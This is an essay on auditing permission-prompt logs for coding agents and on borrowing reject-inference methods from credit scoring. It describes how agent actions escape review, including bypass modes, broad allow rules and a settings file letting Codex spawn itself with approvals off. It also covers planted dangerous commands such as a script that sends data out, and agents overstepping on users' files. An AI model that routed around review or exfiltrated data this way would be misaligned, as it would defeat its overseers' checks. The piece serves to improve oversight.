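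Some kinds of action were never approved because a policy forbids them. Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. A developer doesn't need to see the results of leaked passwords to keep the rule against sending secrets out, so the audit should separate groups that a policy forbids from groups that reviewers deny out of habit. Reviewers may well be denying the installs from an unfamiliar source out of habit.

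### The LendingClub applications

Mansouri's study includes real data from LendingClub, an American online lender. In 2012, LendingClub received 390,644 applications that were either rejected or led to a loan with a known final result. It issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The other 337,277 applications were rejected, so the data don't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

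LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 that year. The record includes 180,903 applications with scores below 660 (46% of the total) and another 23,097 with no usable score. Neither group received any loans. Overlap was also poor among the remaining applicants. A model of LendingClub's decisions gave 75% of all applicants less than a 2% chance of a loan, but only 52% of applicants were in the two groups without loans.

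Mansouri bounds the average squared error of a default-prediction model over the 5% of applicants for whom it does worst. The method assumes overlap, and that the odds of default among rejected applicants differ by at most a factor Γ from the odds among accepted applicants with the same features. Under these assumptions, it produces a range guaranteed to contain the true error at a chosen confidence level.

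Below 660 there are no accepted applicants with the same features, so there are no observed odds for Γ to multiply. Mansouri fills in the missing odds with a model fitted to issued loans and extended to everyone else. The paper states that this is extrapolation and that the guarantee doesn't cover these results, so they are estimates rather than certificates.

| Prediction model | Error on issued loans | Estimated error on all applicants, Γ = 1 | Estimated error on all applicants, Γ = 2 |
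|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |
| Logistic regression, defaults counted double | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |
| Always predict a 50% chance of default | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Of the three fitted models, the one that looks best on issued loans looks worst once the rejected applicants are included. This is good evidence that a ranking based on accepted cases is fragile, but weaker evidence for the new ranking, which depends on the extrapolated odds. Gradient boosting's lead over plain logistic regression disappears at a Γ of about 2.2.

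Only the last row of the table gives a result that is certain for all applicants. A prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the borrower defaults, so the missing outcomes don't affect it, but that prediction is useless for choosing borrowers.

The method worked reasonably well where Mansouri could check it. In each of 20 trials, the study hid about 55% of the issued loans, whose results are known, choosing them in a way that depended on the result. With the correct Γ of 3 and an allowance for sampling error, the ranges contained the true error in at least 19 trials for each model. Without that allowance, the ranges settled 37 of 120 rankings, all correctly. Assuming no hidden difference (Γ = 1) settled all 120 but got 16 wrong. These trials don't test the method on applicants below 660.

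The emptiest groups aren't always the best place to look first. In the same data, Mansouri removed 61% of the ambiguity by recovering about 16% of the hidden results, chosen by how much each was expected to narrow the range. Choosing at random removed 16% of the ambiguity, and starting with the cases least likely to have been observed removed 9%. A developer with a list of marked groups should likewise begin with those where an answer could change the approval rule.

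### Actions that never reach the reviewer

The audit has so far covered reviewed requests, but many of an agent's actions run without review. Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. Actions inside the sandbox go ahead without review, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex's use within OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to an automated reviewer, which denied 7.

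Claude Code can run actions without prompting the user in several ways. In auto mode, it applies the user's own rules first, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory, and sends most of the remaining actions to a classifier. In "accept edits" mode, ordinary deletions inside the working directory also run without a prompt. A sandbox setting can let shell commands run without a prompt too.

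Users also turn review off. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It also found that 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules at OpenAI, and one settings file that always let Codex start another copy of itself with approvals switched off.

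Anthropic's figures are from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules, so more of these commands now reach the classifier, but those that match narrow rules still skip it.

These routes distort the counts in different ways. If a user clicks "don't ask again" for a test command and the agent runs it 500 more times, the log contains 501 approvals, but the user made only one judgement. Dropping the 500 also skews the sample, because the remaining requests are riskier than the agent's work as a whole. Denials can be automatic too. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode, meant for unattended runs, rejects every action that would otherwise prompt the user, so a group with no approvals may have had no human reviewer.

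Bypass mode may produce outcomes for kinds of action that reviewers always deny. If some users ran installs from the unfamiliar source in bypass mode, the results would be the first evidence about those installs. But people may choose bypass mode because they are working in a disposable container where little can go wrong, and a command that did no harm in a sandbox without network access might do harm outside it. The audit should therefore count each route separately, and a developer should pool outcomes across routes only if it has reason to think the risks are similar.

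### What the log should record

Many of these problems are easy to prevent when designing the log but hard to repair afterwards. The last column describes the activity records that Claude Code exports, according to Anthropic's manual.

| Field | What it is for | In Claude Code's export |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action, as proposed and as run | Grouping requests by target and scope | Command text only with detailed logging on |
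| What the reviewer saw | Working out what could have influenced the decision | Command and short description, with detailed logging on |
| Reviewer's identity | Comparing reviewers, and separating versions of an automated one | User account, and whether the decision came from a user, a hook (a custom script) or configuration |
| Rule in force | Separating judgements from automatic decisions | "config", without the rule that matched |
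| Probability of approval | Weighting outcomes later | No field in the decision entry |
| Reason for denial | Separating danger from preference or bad timing | No field, though a "No" and a dismissed prompt have different codes |
| Later outcomes | Learning about harm | Whether the tool ran without an error |

The action needs two entries because the approval step can rewrite a command before it runs. With a single entry, as in LendingClub's data, the loan amount for an accepted applicant can be the amount after the credit department reduced it, while for a rejected applicant it is the amount requested. A model could partly learn to tell the two groups apart by how LendingClub recorded the amount.

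For an automated reviewer, the log should keep the exact input and the model version. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, so the full session transcript includes information the classifier didn't receive. The model can also vary between sessions, because users can choose another one and Claude Code switches to a fallback when the default is unavailable.

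Nobody can record a human reviewer's probability of approving a request, so developers have to estimate it from many decisions. But if a gate approves some requests at random, the probability is known when the decision is made, and the system should log it then. A developer who tries to reconstruct it months later may find that the gate's rule has changed several times.

Later outcomes usually have to come from other systems. At OpenAI, when security software on a computer flags something unusual that Codex did, an AI triage agent looks up the original request, the approval decisions and the tool results in Codex's logs. The finding should go back into the log under the action's identifier, with the date of the last check, because a deletion can look harmless for weeks until somebody needs the file. Mansouri counted only loans that had been repaid or written off, since an open loan may still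 default.

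## Measuring how often the reviewers are wrong

Even a log with all of these fields wouldn't show how often its reviewers are wrong, because it records their decisions but not the correct ones. A developer has to get the correct decisions from another source, and each source reveals different mistakes.

### What an approval rate can't show

Call a request dangerous if a careful reviewer who knew all the relevant facts would deny it. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous. Let c be the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of dangerous requests they deny, and f the share of safe requests they deny. The overall denial rate is

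D = p × c + (1 − p) × f

The log gives D but none of the other three numbers. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code's users deny about 3% of permission prompts, down from 7% in its March article. A 3% denial rate is equally consistent with a perfect reviewer who receives 3% dangerous requests and a reviewer who pays no attention and denies 3% of requests at random.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code presents them for approval. The contrast shows that people don't accept everything the tool proposes, but it is weak evidence about their accuracy. A single command is usually a routine step, while a user can reject a plan because it leaves something out or takes an odd approach, so even careful reviewers would reject far more plans than commands.

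Review times can also hint at reviewer mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once people are judged by it. Because a fast approval can still be correct, these signs can show a developer where to look for mistakes but not how often reviewers make them.

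Three other measurements can, at least in part:

| Measurement | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tests | Yes | Only if some of the planted requests are safe | Dangers nobody thought to plant |
| Independent second review | Yes, if the second reviewer disagrees | Yes, if the second reviewer disagrees | Mistakes both reviewers make |
| Follow-up of approved actions | Yes, if the harm comes to light | No | Everything about denied actions |

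### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest planted test of coding-agent approvals so far. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier.

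| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Neither caught the 110 commands in the middle row, about one in ten. With this many testers, the human catch rate could vary between roughly 12% and 16% by chance alone.

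Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The catch rate of ordinary users may not be 13.6%. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose, which would make them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated would make them more careful. Every planted command was blatantly dangerous, so the result doesn't cover less obvious dangers, such as a deletion in a directory that happens to be shared. Anthropic also makes the classifier that came out ahead, and used the result to justify making it the default.

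The article gives no figure for safe commands that the testers denied, either. Without one, a tester who denied everything would count as perfect. (The classifier's own errors on safe actions come up later, with the evaluation of new rules.)

### People who expect danger catch more of it

Other studies found much higher catch rates, such as the 60% among Yan's participants who approved every action by hand.

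Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 volunteers on requests that could look harmless in isolation. In one, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a report built from invoice rows that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. They approved 24.2% when the screen linked those steps to the pending action, but the study was too small to show that the linking helped.

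Some reviewer error comes from what the prompt leaves out, so a planted test should use the same prompt that reviewers see in their real work.

Alex Wauters collected far more data with a browser game that gives players 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. In August 2026, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reported results from more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about 66% of the threats, and 7% of players approved every prompt.

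| Study | Share of requests that were dangerous or out of bounds | Caught | Safe requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | About 66% | 59% for one command, 45% for another |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 50% | 76% | 14% |

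Wauters acknowledges that the game isn't a controlled study. The players chose to take part, mistakes froze the game for a few seconds as a penalty, and, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, a few people sent made-up scores straight to the server. The overall 66% is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers perform during a working day.

The comparison between commands is more useful, since similar players saw all of them under the same time pressure. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that wipes a disk, but 35% of those that went outside the project, for example to read saved passwords. They did worst on "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and 65% of players approved the command even though the script's text was on screen just above the prompt.

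Players in a hurry caught 88% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of commands that were also clearly dangerous. The studies differ in many ways, but I think expectation explains most of the gap. The game's players knew they were looking for threats, and a third of what they saw was a threat. Dangerous requests were rare in Anthropic's study, as they are in real sessions. People who aren't looking for trouble seem to miss it in other settings too. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of people given just a one-time disclaimer noticed anything wrong with a compromised agent.

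A reviewer who is generally diligent may still not check every action closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review.

### Running planted tests on a real team

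Mitchell and colleagues propose routinely planting known errors in an agent's output and, when a reviewer misses one, giving that reviewer a break, a different task or retraining. They argue for this in a position paper and do not test it. A developer would need to settle a few practical points to apply it to permission prompts.

The gate has to block the planted action whatever the reviewer clicks. The action should appear at a random point in the session, or a drop in the catch rate could reflect where the developer placed the tests. The log must mark it as a test so that nobody later trains on a request the agent never made. Planting safe requests that look alarming, such as clearing out a build folder, would measure wrong denials in the same way. In the game, players blocked the build folder request 45% of the time.

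A small number of planted commands gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 14 of 100, the true rate could be between about 9% and 22%. Splitting the 100 among several kinds of danger makes the estimate for each kind less precise, but the game's results suggest that a single average would not show which kinds reviewers nearly always miss.

Frequent tests also change how reviewers behave. Reviewers who know that one prompt in fifty is a planted test will read more carefully. This is good for safety, but their catch rate no longer shows how well a team would do without the tests.

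### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can also judge a sample of logged requests without knowing the first decision. This checks decisions on real requests rather than planted tests, and the second reviewer can disagree with denials, which follow-up can't check. In the invented log, for example, a second reviewer might recognize the package source that was unfamiliar to the first and say that its installs are fine.

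A second reviewer who is checking whether the first judged well needs to see exactly what was on the first reviewer's screen. If the aim is instead to find out whether the action was dangerous, the second reviewer needs all the available information, including facts that came to light afterwards.

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. If both deny the installs out of habit, the second review won't reveal the mistake. The same source may also have persuaded them both. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent's help. On each of several judgement calls, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and when asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated its arguments.

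Two reviewers who both read an agent's explanation of why a command is safe are not independent. The second should see the command without the explanation. Anthropic similarly removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input, to prevent the agent's arguments from causing bad decisions.

Anthropic's experiment shows how much a pair of reviewers can overlook. Suppose we didn't know how many dangerous commands there were, and had only the ones that the testers or the classifier caught. If the two made their mistakes independently, the testers' catch rate on the commands the classifier caught, 137 out of 937, would also be their catch rate overall. The 143 commands they blocked would then imply a total of

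143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands. This method would estimate that both missed another 35, but they actually missed 110. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116), presumably because some commands were hard for both. Real reviewers probably also find the same commands hard, so such estimates will tend to make them look better than they are.

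### Following up approved actions

Follow-up starts from what happened. Someone checks a sample of approved actions later, or traces a known harm back to the approval.

Anthropic re-graded sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7, about as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions under the classifier. The 6.3% isn't an error rate for reviewers, because it leaves out every session that the safety systems didn't flag, and one session can contain hundreds of approvals.

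To test its classifier, Anthropic collected real cases in which the agent had overstepped, drawing on actions that employees had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards, but it ended up with only 52.

Tracing harms backwards is also difficult because often nobody reviewed the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, which overlap slightly with the 80, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. Only these 31 involve a person's judgement on a particular request, and the unclear prompt was part of the cause.

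Calculating a catch rate from follow-up also requires the number of dangerous requests that reviewers stopped, which a second review can supply. Of the actions in the invented log that would actually do harm, reviewers stopped 183 and approved 38, a catch rate of 83%. If only half of the 38 came to light, the catch rate would appear to be 183 of 202, or 91%.

### What the errors do to training labels

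Reviewers' errors end up in the labels of any model trained on their decisions.

This example assumes that 50 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. At a denial rate of 3%, reviewers deny 300 requests. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 7 of the 300 denials are of dangerous requests. The other 293 are of safe requests, which a user might deny for various reasons. The remaining 43 dangerous requests go into the training data labelled "approved".

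| Dangerous requests assumed | Labelled "denied" | Labelled "approved" | Share of the 300 denials that concern danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 7 | 43 | 2.3% |
| 200 | 27 | 173 | 9.1% |

The assumed number of dangerous requests changes what share of the denials are for dangerous requests, but 86% of dangerous requests get the wrong label in every row. The 86% depends on the catch rate, which here comes from hired testers, while the 3% comes from real users. At the 60% catch rate of Yan's participants, reviewers would catch 30 of the 50 dangerous requests, and these would make up a tenth of the denials.

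A denial still carries some information. In the example with 50 dangerous requests, reviewers deny 13.6% of those and 2.9% of the safe ones, so a dangerous request is 4.6 times as likely to be denied. If the errors fell evenly across all kinds of request, a developer who knew c and f could undo them. For a kind of request with features X, the chance of danger would be

( P(A = 0 | X) − f ) / ( c − f )

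With these numbers, a kind of action that reviewers deny 3.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and one denied 4.5% of the time would have a 15% chance. Because the correction divides by such a small difference, an error of one percentage point in the denial rate becomes an error of more than nine points in the estimated chance of danger.

Fatigue makes reviewers less reliable. If they still deny about 3% of safe requests late in a session but only 5% of dangerous ones, their decisions barely distinguish the two. Some participants in Salerno and colleagues' study also skipped review under time pressure, so a run of approvals may reflect a deadline more than the reviewer's judgement. A developer can log how many prompts the reviewer had already answered in the session and give later decisions less weight.

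Reviewers' error rates also vary by the kind of threat. In the game, the share of threats that players approved ranged from 12% for the obviously destructive kind to 65% for "npm run analyze". A model trained on those decisions would learn to block disk wipes and allow the script. The formula above would not help, because it needs a separate c for each kind of danger, and a developer can only measure c for the kinds they thought to test.

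## Filling in the outcomes of denied actions by reject inference

Even a perfect reviewer would leave the outcomes of denied actions missing. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants, and since at least 1979 they have tried to solve it by estimating how those applicants would have repaid. This practice is called reject inference. The estimates can somewhat improve a model, but they depend on assumptions about the rejected applicants that the lender's own records can't confirm.

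### How the methods work

The simplest choice is to train only on approved actions. This works if outcomes are missing at random and the model has the right mathematical form. The opposite choice is to label every denied action "harmful" and add it to the training data, which assumes that the reviewer never denies anything harmless.

In the hard cutoff method, the analyst trains a model on the approved actions and uses it to estimate the risk of harm from each denied one. The analyst labels denied actions above a risk threshold "harmful" and the rest "harmless", then trains a second model on all the actions, approved and denied. This assumes that the first model is as accurate for denied actions as for approved ones. The labels also discard the size of the risk, so an action with a 5% risk of harm is treated as harmless.

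Parcelling can account for denied actions being riskier than approved actions with the same score. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, describe the steps for loans. A model trained on accepted cases scores both accepted and rejected ones, and the analyst sorts them into bands by score. In each band, the analyst multiplies the bad rate among accepted cases by a "prejudice factor" and labels that share of the rejected cases bad, picking them at random. A factor of 1 means assuming that accepted and rejected cases with the same score are equally risky. The analyst has to choose any other factor by judgement.

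Reweighting leaves the rejected cases unlabeled and gives the accepted cases more weight to represent them. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2004) tests a version in which a model of past decisions predicts each applicant's chance of acceptance, and the analyst sorts applicants into bands by that prediction. In a band with A accepted and R rejected applicants, each accepted applicant counts (A + R) / A times. This weight estimates 1/e(X), the inverse of the propensity, so the method needs both missing at random and overlap.

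Self-learning labels a few rejected cases at a time. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* sets out the standard procedure:

1. Train a model on the accepted cases and score the rejected ones.
2. Label only the rejected cases with the most extreme scores, and move them into the training data.
3. Retrain, score the remaining rejected cases, and repeat until no confident predictions are left.

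The procedure assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. Lenders break that assumption whenever they use a scoring model to decide whom to accept. The first model's mistakes about rejected applicants then become training data for the second.

### What they give for the denied deletions

All 1,000 deletions look the same in the invented log of 10,000 requests. Any model trained on the 500 approved deletions therefore predicts their harm rate, 5.8%, for each of the 500 denied ones, but the true rate among the denied deletions is 36.2%.

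| Method | Denied deletions assumed harmful | Resulting harm rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore denied actions | No assumption made | 5.8% |
| Label them all harmful | 500 | 52.9% |
| Extrapolate the approved rate | 29 | 5.8% |
| Hard cutoff at 1/11 | 0 | 2.9% |
| Parcelling with a factor of 3 | 87 | 11.6% |
| Reweight by inverse propensity | None labelled; approved ones count double | 5.8% |
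| Truth | 181 | 21% |

Extrapolation adds 500 rows to the training data without changing the estimate. Hard cutoff makes the estimate worse than ignoring the denials would, because 5.8% is below the threshold and all 500 rows are labeled harmless.

Parcelling with a factor of 3 gives the denied deletions a harm rate of 17.4%, about half the true figure. The correct factor is 6.2, which nobody could learn from this log. But a wrong factor can still lead to the right decision. With the earlier cut-off of 1/11, an automatic rule should deny deletions if their overall harm rate is above 9.1%, and any factor above about 2.1 puts the estimated rate above that level. An analyst who can't defend a particular factor may still be able to argue that denied deletions are at least twice as risky as approved ones.

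Reweighting fails here only because the log doesn't record each deletion's target. If it did, each approved scratch deletion would get a weight of 1/0.9 and each approved shared one a weight of 1/0.1. The 9 harmful scratch deletions would then count as 10 and the 20 harmful shared ones as 200, which gives the true rate of 21%. The estimate would be less precise, because it would depend heavily on the 50 approved deletions of shared data. After weighting, the 500 approved deletions would be about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones.

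Real weights can be far more uneven. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% from new ones. One accepted application got a weight of 307, and the 4,000 accepted applications together were about as informative as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out the 3,872 new customers cuts the largest weight to 50, but the bank most wants to know about them.

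Weighting can't help with the 200 denied installs, because no install was approved. Self-learning would label them anyway. A model like the regression described earlier, which gives installs the same risk as routine commands, scores them lower than any other denied action. Self-learning would therefore add them to the training data first, labeled "harmless". The next model would be more confident that installs are harmless, because its training data would include 200 installs with that label. Of those labels, 198 would be correct, but self-learning would have assigned the same labels if every package had been malicious.

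Ribeiro and Raimundo also describe fuzzy augmentation, which adds each rejected case twice, once as good, weighted by its probability of acceptance, and once as bad, weighted by its probability of rejection. This method estimates that 50% of the denied deletions would have been harmful, which is closer to the truth than any estimate in the table. For the installs it estimates 100%, when the true figure is 1%. It treats the probability that the reviewer denies an action as the probability that the action is harmful, so its estimates are only as accurate as the reviewer's judgment.

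### Hand and Henley's objection

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), the statisticians David Hand and William Henley sorted reject inference methods into those that extrapolate from accepted applicants, those that use the distribution of rejected applicants, and those that bring in supplementary information. They concluded that the distribution of rejected applicants can't help unless the analyst adds further assumptions.

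A short calculation shows why, for the case where outcomes are missing at random. An approved action with features X and outcome Y contributes P(X) × P(Y | X) to the likelihood, the quantity that a statistical model maximises when it fits the data. For a denied action nobody knows Y, so its contribution is the sum over both possibilities:

P(X) × P(Y = 1 | X) + P(X) × P(Y = 0 | X) = P(X)

If the outcome Y of a denied action is missing at random, its two probabilities add up to 1, and the action provides no information about harm. From another thousand denied deletions, the analyst could learn how often the agent proposes deletions, but not how often deletions do harm. If outcomes are not missing at random, the denial itself is evidence of harm, but its strength depends on how the reviewer decides, which the analyst again has to assume.

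Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, also argues that labelling rejected applicants with a model built on approved ones adds no new information. Tom is not very worried about this in practice, though, because a model trained only on approved applicants "already extrapolates quite well" to the rejected ones.

There are several replies to the objection, each of which accepts its logic but adds an assumption or outside information. One applies when the model has the wrong form. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, consider a lender that fits a straight line to the relation between a feature and repayment. If the relation is a straight line, the accepted applicants are enough to find it, and reweighting only makes the estimate noisier. If the relation curves, the line will fit well among the safest applicants and badly near the margin, where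 the lender's decisions are difficult. Giving more weight to marginal applicants improves the fit there. So the features of rejected cases can be useful without revealing any outcomes, because the analyst can use them to see where the model has to be accurate.

Another approach is to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. Label spreading, one of the methods Ribeiro and Raimundo tested, passes labels from accepted applicants to the rejected applicants who most resemble them. Hand and Henley said that reject inference needs an added assumption of this kind, but the assumption can be wrong.

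The most convincing way to fill in a missing outcome is to find out what actually happened. A rejected borrower often gets a loan from another lender, and a credit bureau records whether they repay it. Crook and Banasik describe a study of business leases by Ash and Meester (2002), which used such records to estimate the share of bad leases at each approval rate. The estimates were considerably closer to the true share than those from accepted leases alone. In some fields, the outcome can be observed without a second lender. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) deals with automated trading on crypto exchanges, where a system that declines to buy a token can still track its price afterwards. This doesn't work for a denied loan or a denied deletion, because the action never happens and has no outcome to observe.

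### A lender that accepted nearly everyone

Testing whether reject inference works requires knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid. One British lender occasionally accepted almost everyone who applied, absorbed the losses, and recorded which applicants it would normally have rejected. Crook and Banasik used its records of 12,208 applicants from 1997. They trained one model on the applicants the lender would normally have accepted, a second on the same applicants with reweighting, and a third on all applicants. They tested all three on a separate sample that also included applicants the lender would normally have rejected.

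One measure of performance was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad loan as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5. The model trained on normally accepted applicants scored 0.7818, and the one trained on all applicants scored 0.7837. Even knowing how the rejected applicants' loans turned out therefore raised AUC by only 0.0019. Reweighting lowered the score to 0.7765, and it also did worse than no correction when the variables were coded differently.

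Changing the cut-off improved accuracy more than retraining the model did. With a cut-off based on the accepted applicants, the uncorrected model classified 70.83% of all applicants correctly. A cut-off based on the bad rate among all applicants raised this to 71.74%, and retraining on all applicants added only another 0.39 points. Testing the uncorrected model only on accepted applicants made it appear 76.19% accurate, which overstated its accuracy by more than either change improved it.

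Banasik and Crook think there was so little to gain because the lender was not very selective. It would normally have accepted two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad, so the accepted group contained plenty of bad borrowers to learn from. To imitate stricter lenders, they built an acceptance model from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the other 9,668 into five bands. With stricter cut-offs, knowing the rejected applicants' outcomes gave a distinct but modest gain. A model that corrects for selection achieved only a little of that gain, and reweighting again made predictions worse.

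### The Monedo loans

Kozodoi and colleagues studied a more selective lender and had far more data. The lender, Monedo (formerly Kreditech), made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Their data include 39,579 loans that Monedo accepted using its scoring model, 18,047 applications it rejected using the model, and 1,967 loans it granted at random without scoring the applicants. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind. By that measure, 39% of the accepted loans and 66% of the random ones were bad.

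The random loans provide a fair test, because they include people whom Monedo would normally reject. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on the accepted loans, handling the rejected applications in various ways, and tested each model on the random loans. The last column below gives the average share of bad loans the lender would have had if it had accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants that the model ranked safest.

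| Treatment of rejected applications | AUC | Bad loans among the safest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Label all bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Ignore | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant bad was the worst method, although most of those labels were probably right. Monedo had accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random loans represent the same stream of applicants, between about 73% and 84% of the rejected ones would have gone bad. But the wrong labels are on good borrowers to whom the old scoring model gave poor scores, so the new model learns to give them poor scores too. A developer who labels every denied action harmful would make a worse version of this mistake, because only 183 of the 700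 denied requests in the invented log, or 26%, would have done harm.

Parcelling did slightly better than ignoring the rejected applications on AUC, but no better on the share of bad loans. Rejected applicants were roughly twice as risky as accepted ones overall, yet the researchers chose a prejudice factor of 1 after trying 1, 2 and 3. This makes sense if the score already captures why rejected applicants are riskier, so that accepted and rejected applicants with the same score are about equally risky. The denied deletions need a factor of 6.2 because the log doesn't contain what the reviewer knew.

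Reweighting was sensitive to how the researchers estimated the weights. The table shows the version they chose, but across ten versions the AUC ranged from 0.793 to about 0.805, and several were worse than not reweighting. Labels from a credit bureau's rating didn't help either. A rating summarises someone's past, which is weaker evidence than the record of a loan they took out after the rejection.

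### Bias-aware self-learning

The best method in the table is the researchers' own, which changes ordinary self-learning in several ways:

1. A program that detects unusual cases compares each rejected application with the accepted ones. The method can drop those least like them, where predictions are unreliable, and those most like them, which add little.
2. A logistic regression labels the remaining cases. It is a simpler model than the one that will eventually score applicants, and less inclined to extreme predictions.
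3. In each round, the method looks at a random 30% of the rejected applications. It labels the safest-looking 1% of these good and the riskiest-looking 2% bad, since rejected applicants are more often bad than accepted ones.
4. A more powerful model, made of many small decision trees, trains on the enlarged data. The process stops after five rounds, or sooner if performance stops improving.

Ordinary self-learning scored an AUC of 0.806 on the same loans, and its share of bad loans (23.9%) was the same as with no correction. Most of the benefit therefore came from carefully choosing which rejected applications to label and how to label them. The method's designers ran the comparison themselves, on one lender's data, but the random loans make it a much stronger test than most in this field.

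Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender, which let them see every outcome. The lender received 500 batches of 100 applicants, of whom 70% were bad risks, accepted 15% of each batch and retrained its model each time. Ignoring the rejected applicants raised the share of bad loans by about 6 percentage points, compared with a model trained on every outcome. Bias-aware self-learning removed about a quarter of that increase.

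The simulation suggests that labelling a small share of rejected applicants works better than labelling all of them. The best models used labels for only about 3% to 9% of rejected applicants. Adding every rejected applicant made the training data look like the whole population, but the errors in the labels outweighed that benefit.

It also shows that the method helped when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, and helped most when 2% to 5% of accepted loans were bad. The method helped less when good and bad applicants were hard to tell apart. When people overrode more than about 20% of the model's decisions for reasons outside the data, a Heckman-type model, which corrects for hidden reasons behind a decision, did better.

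### Estimating performance with the rejected cases included

Rejected cases were more useful for testing models than for training them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* ranked a set of models by their AUC on accepted loans, and again by their AUC on a sample that included applicants the lender would have rejected. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the best model by its AUC on accepted loans was about as good as choosing at random.

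The Bayesian evaluation that Kozodoi and colleagues propose is a way to include rejected cases in a test without knowing their outcomes. It works like this:

1. Combine accepted cases, which have outcomes, with rejected cases from the same period, in the proportions in which they arrive.
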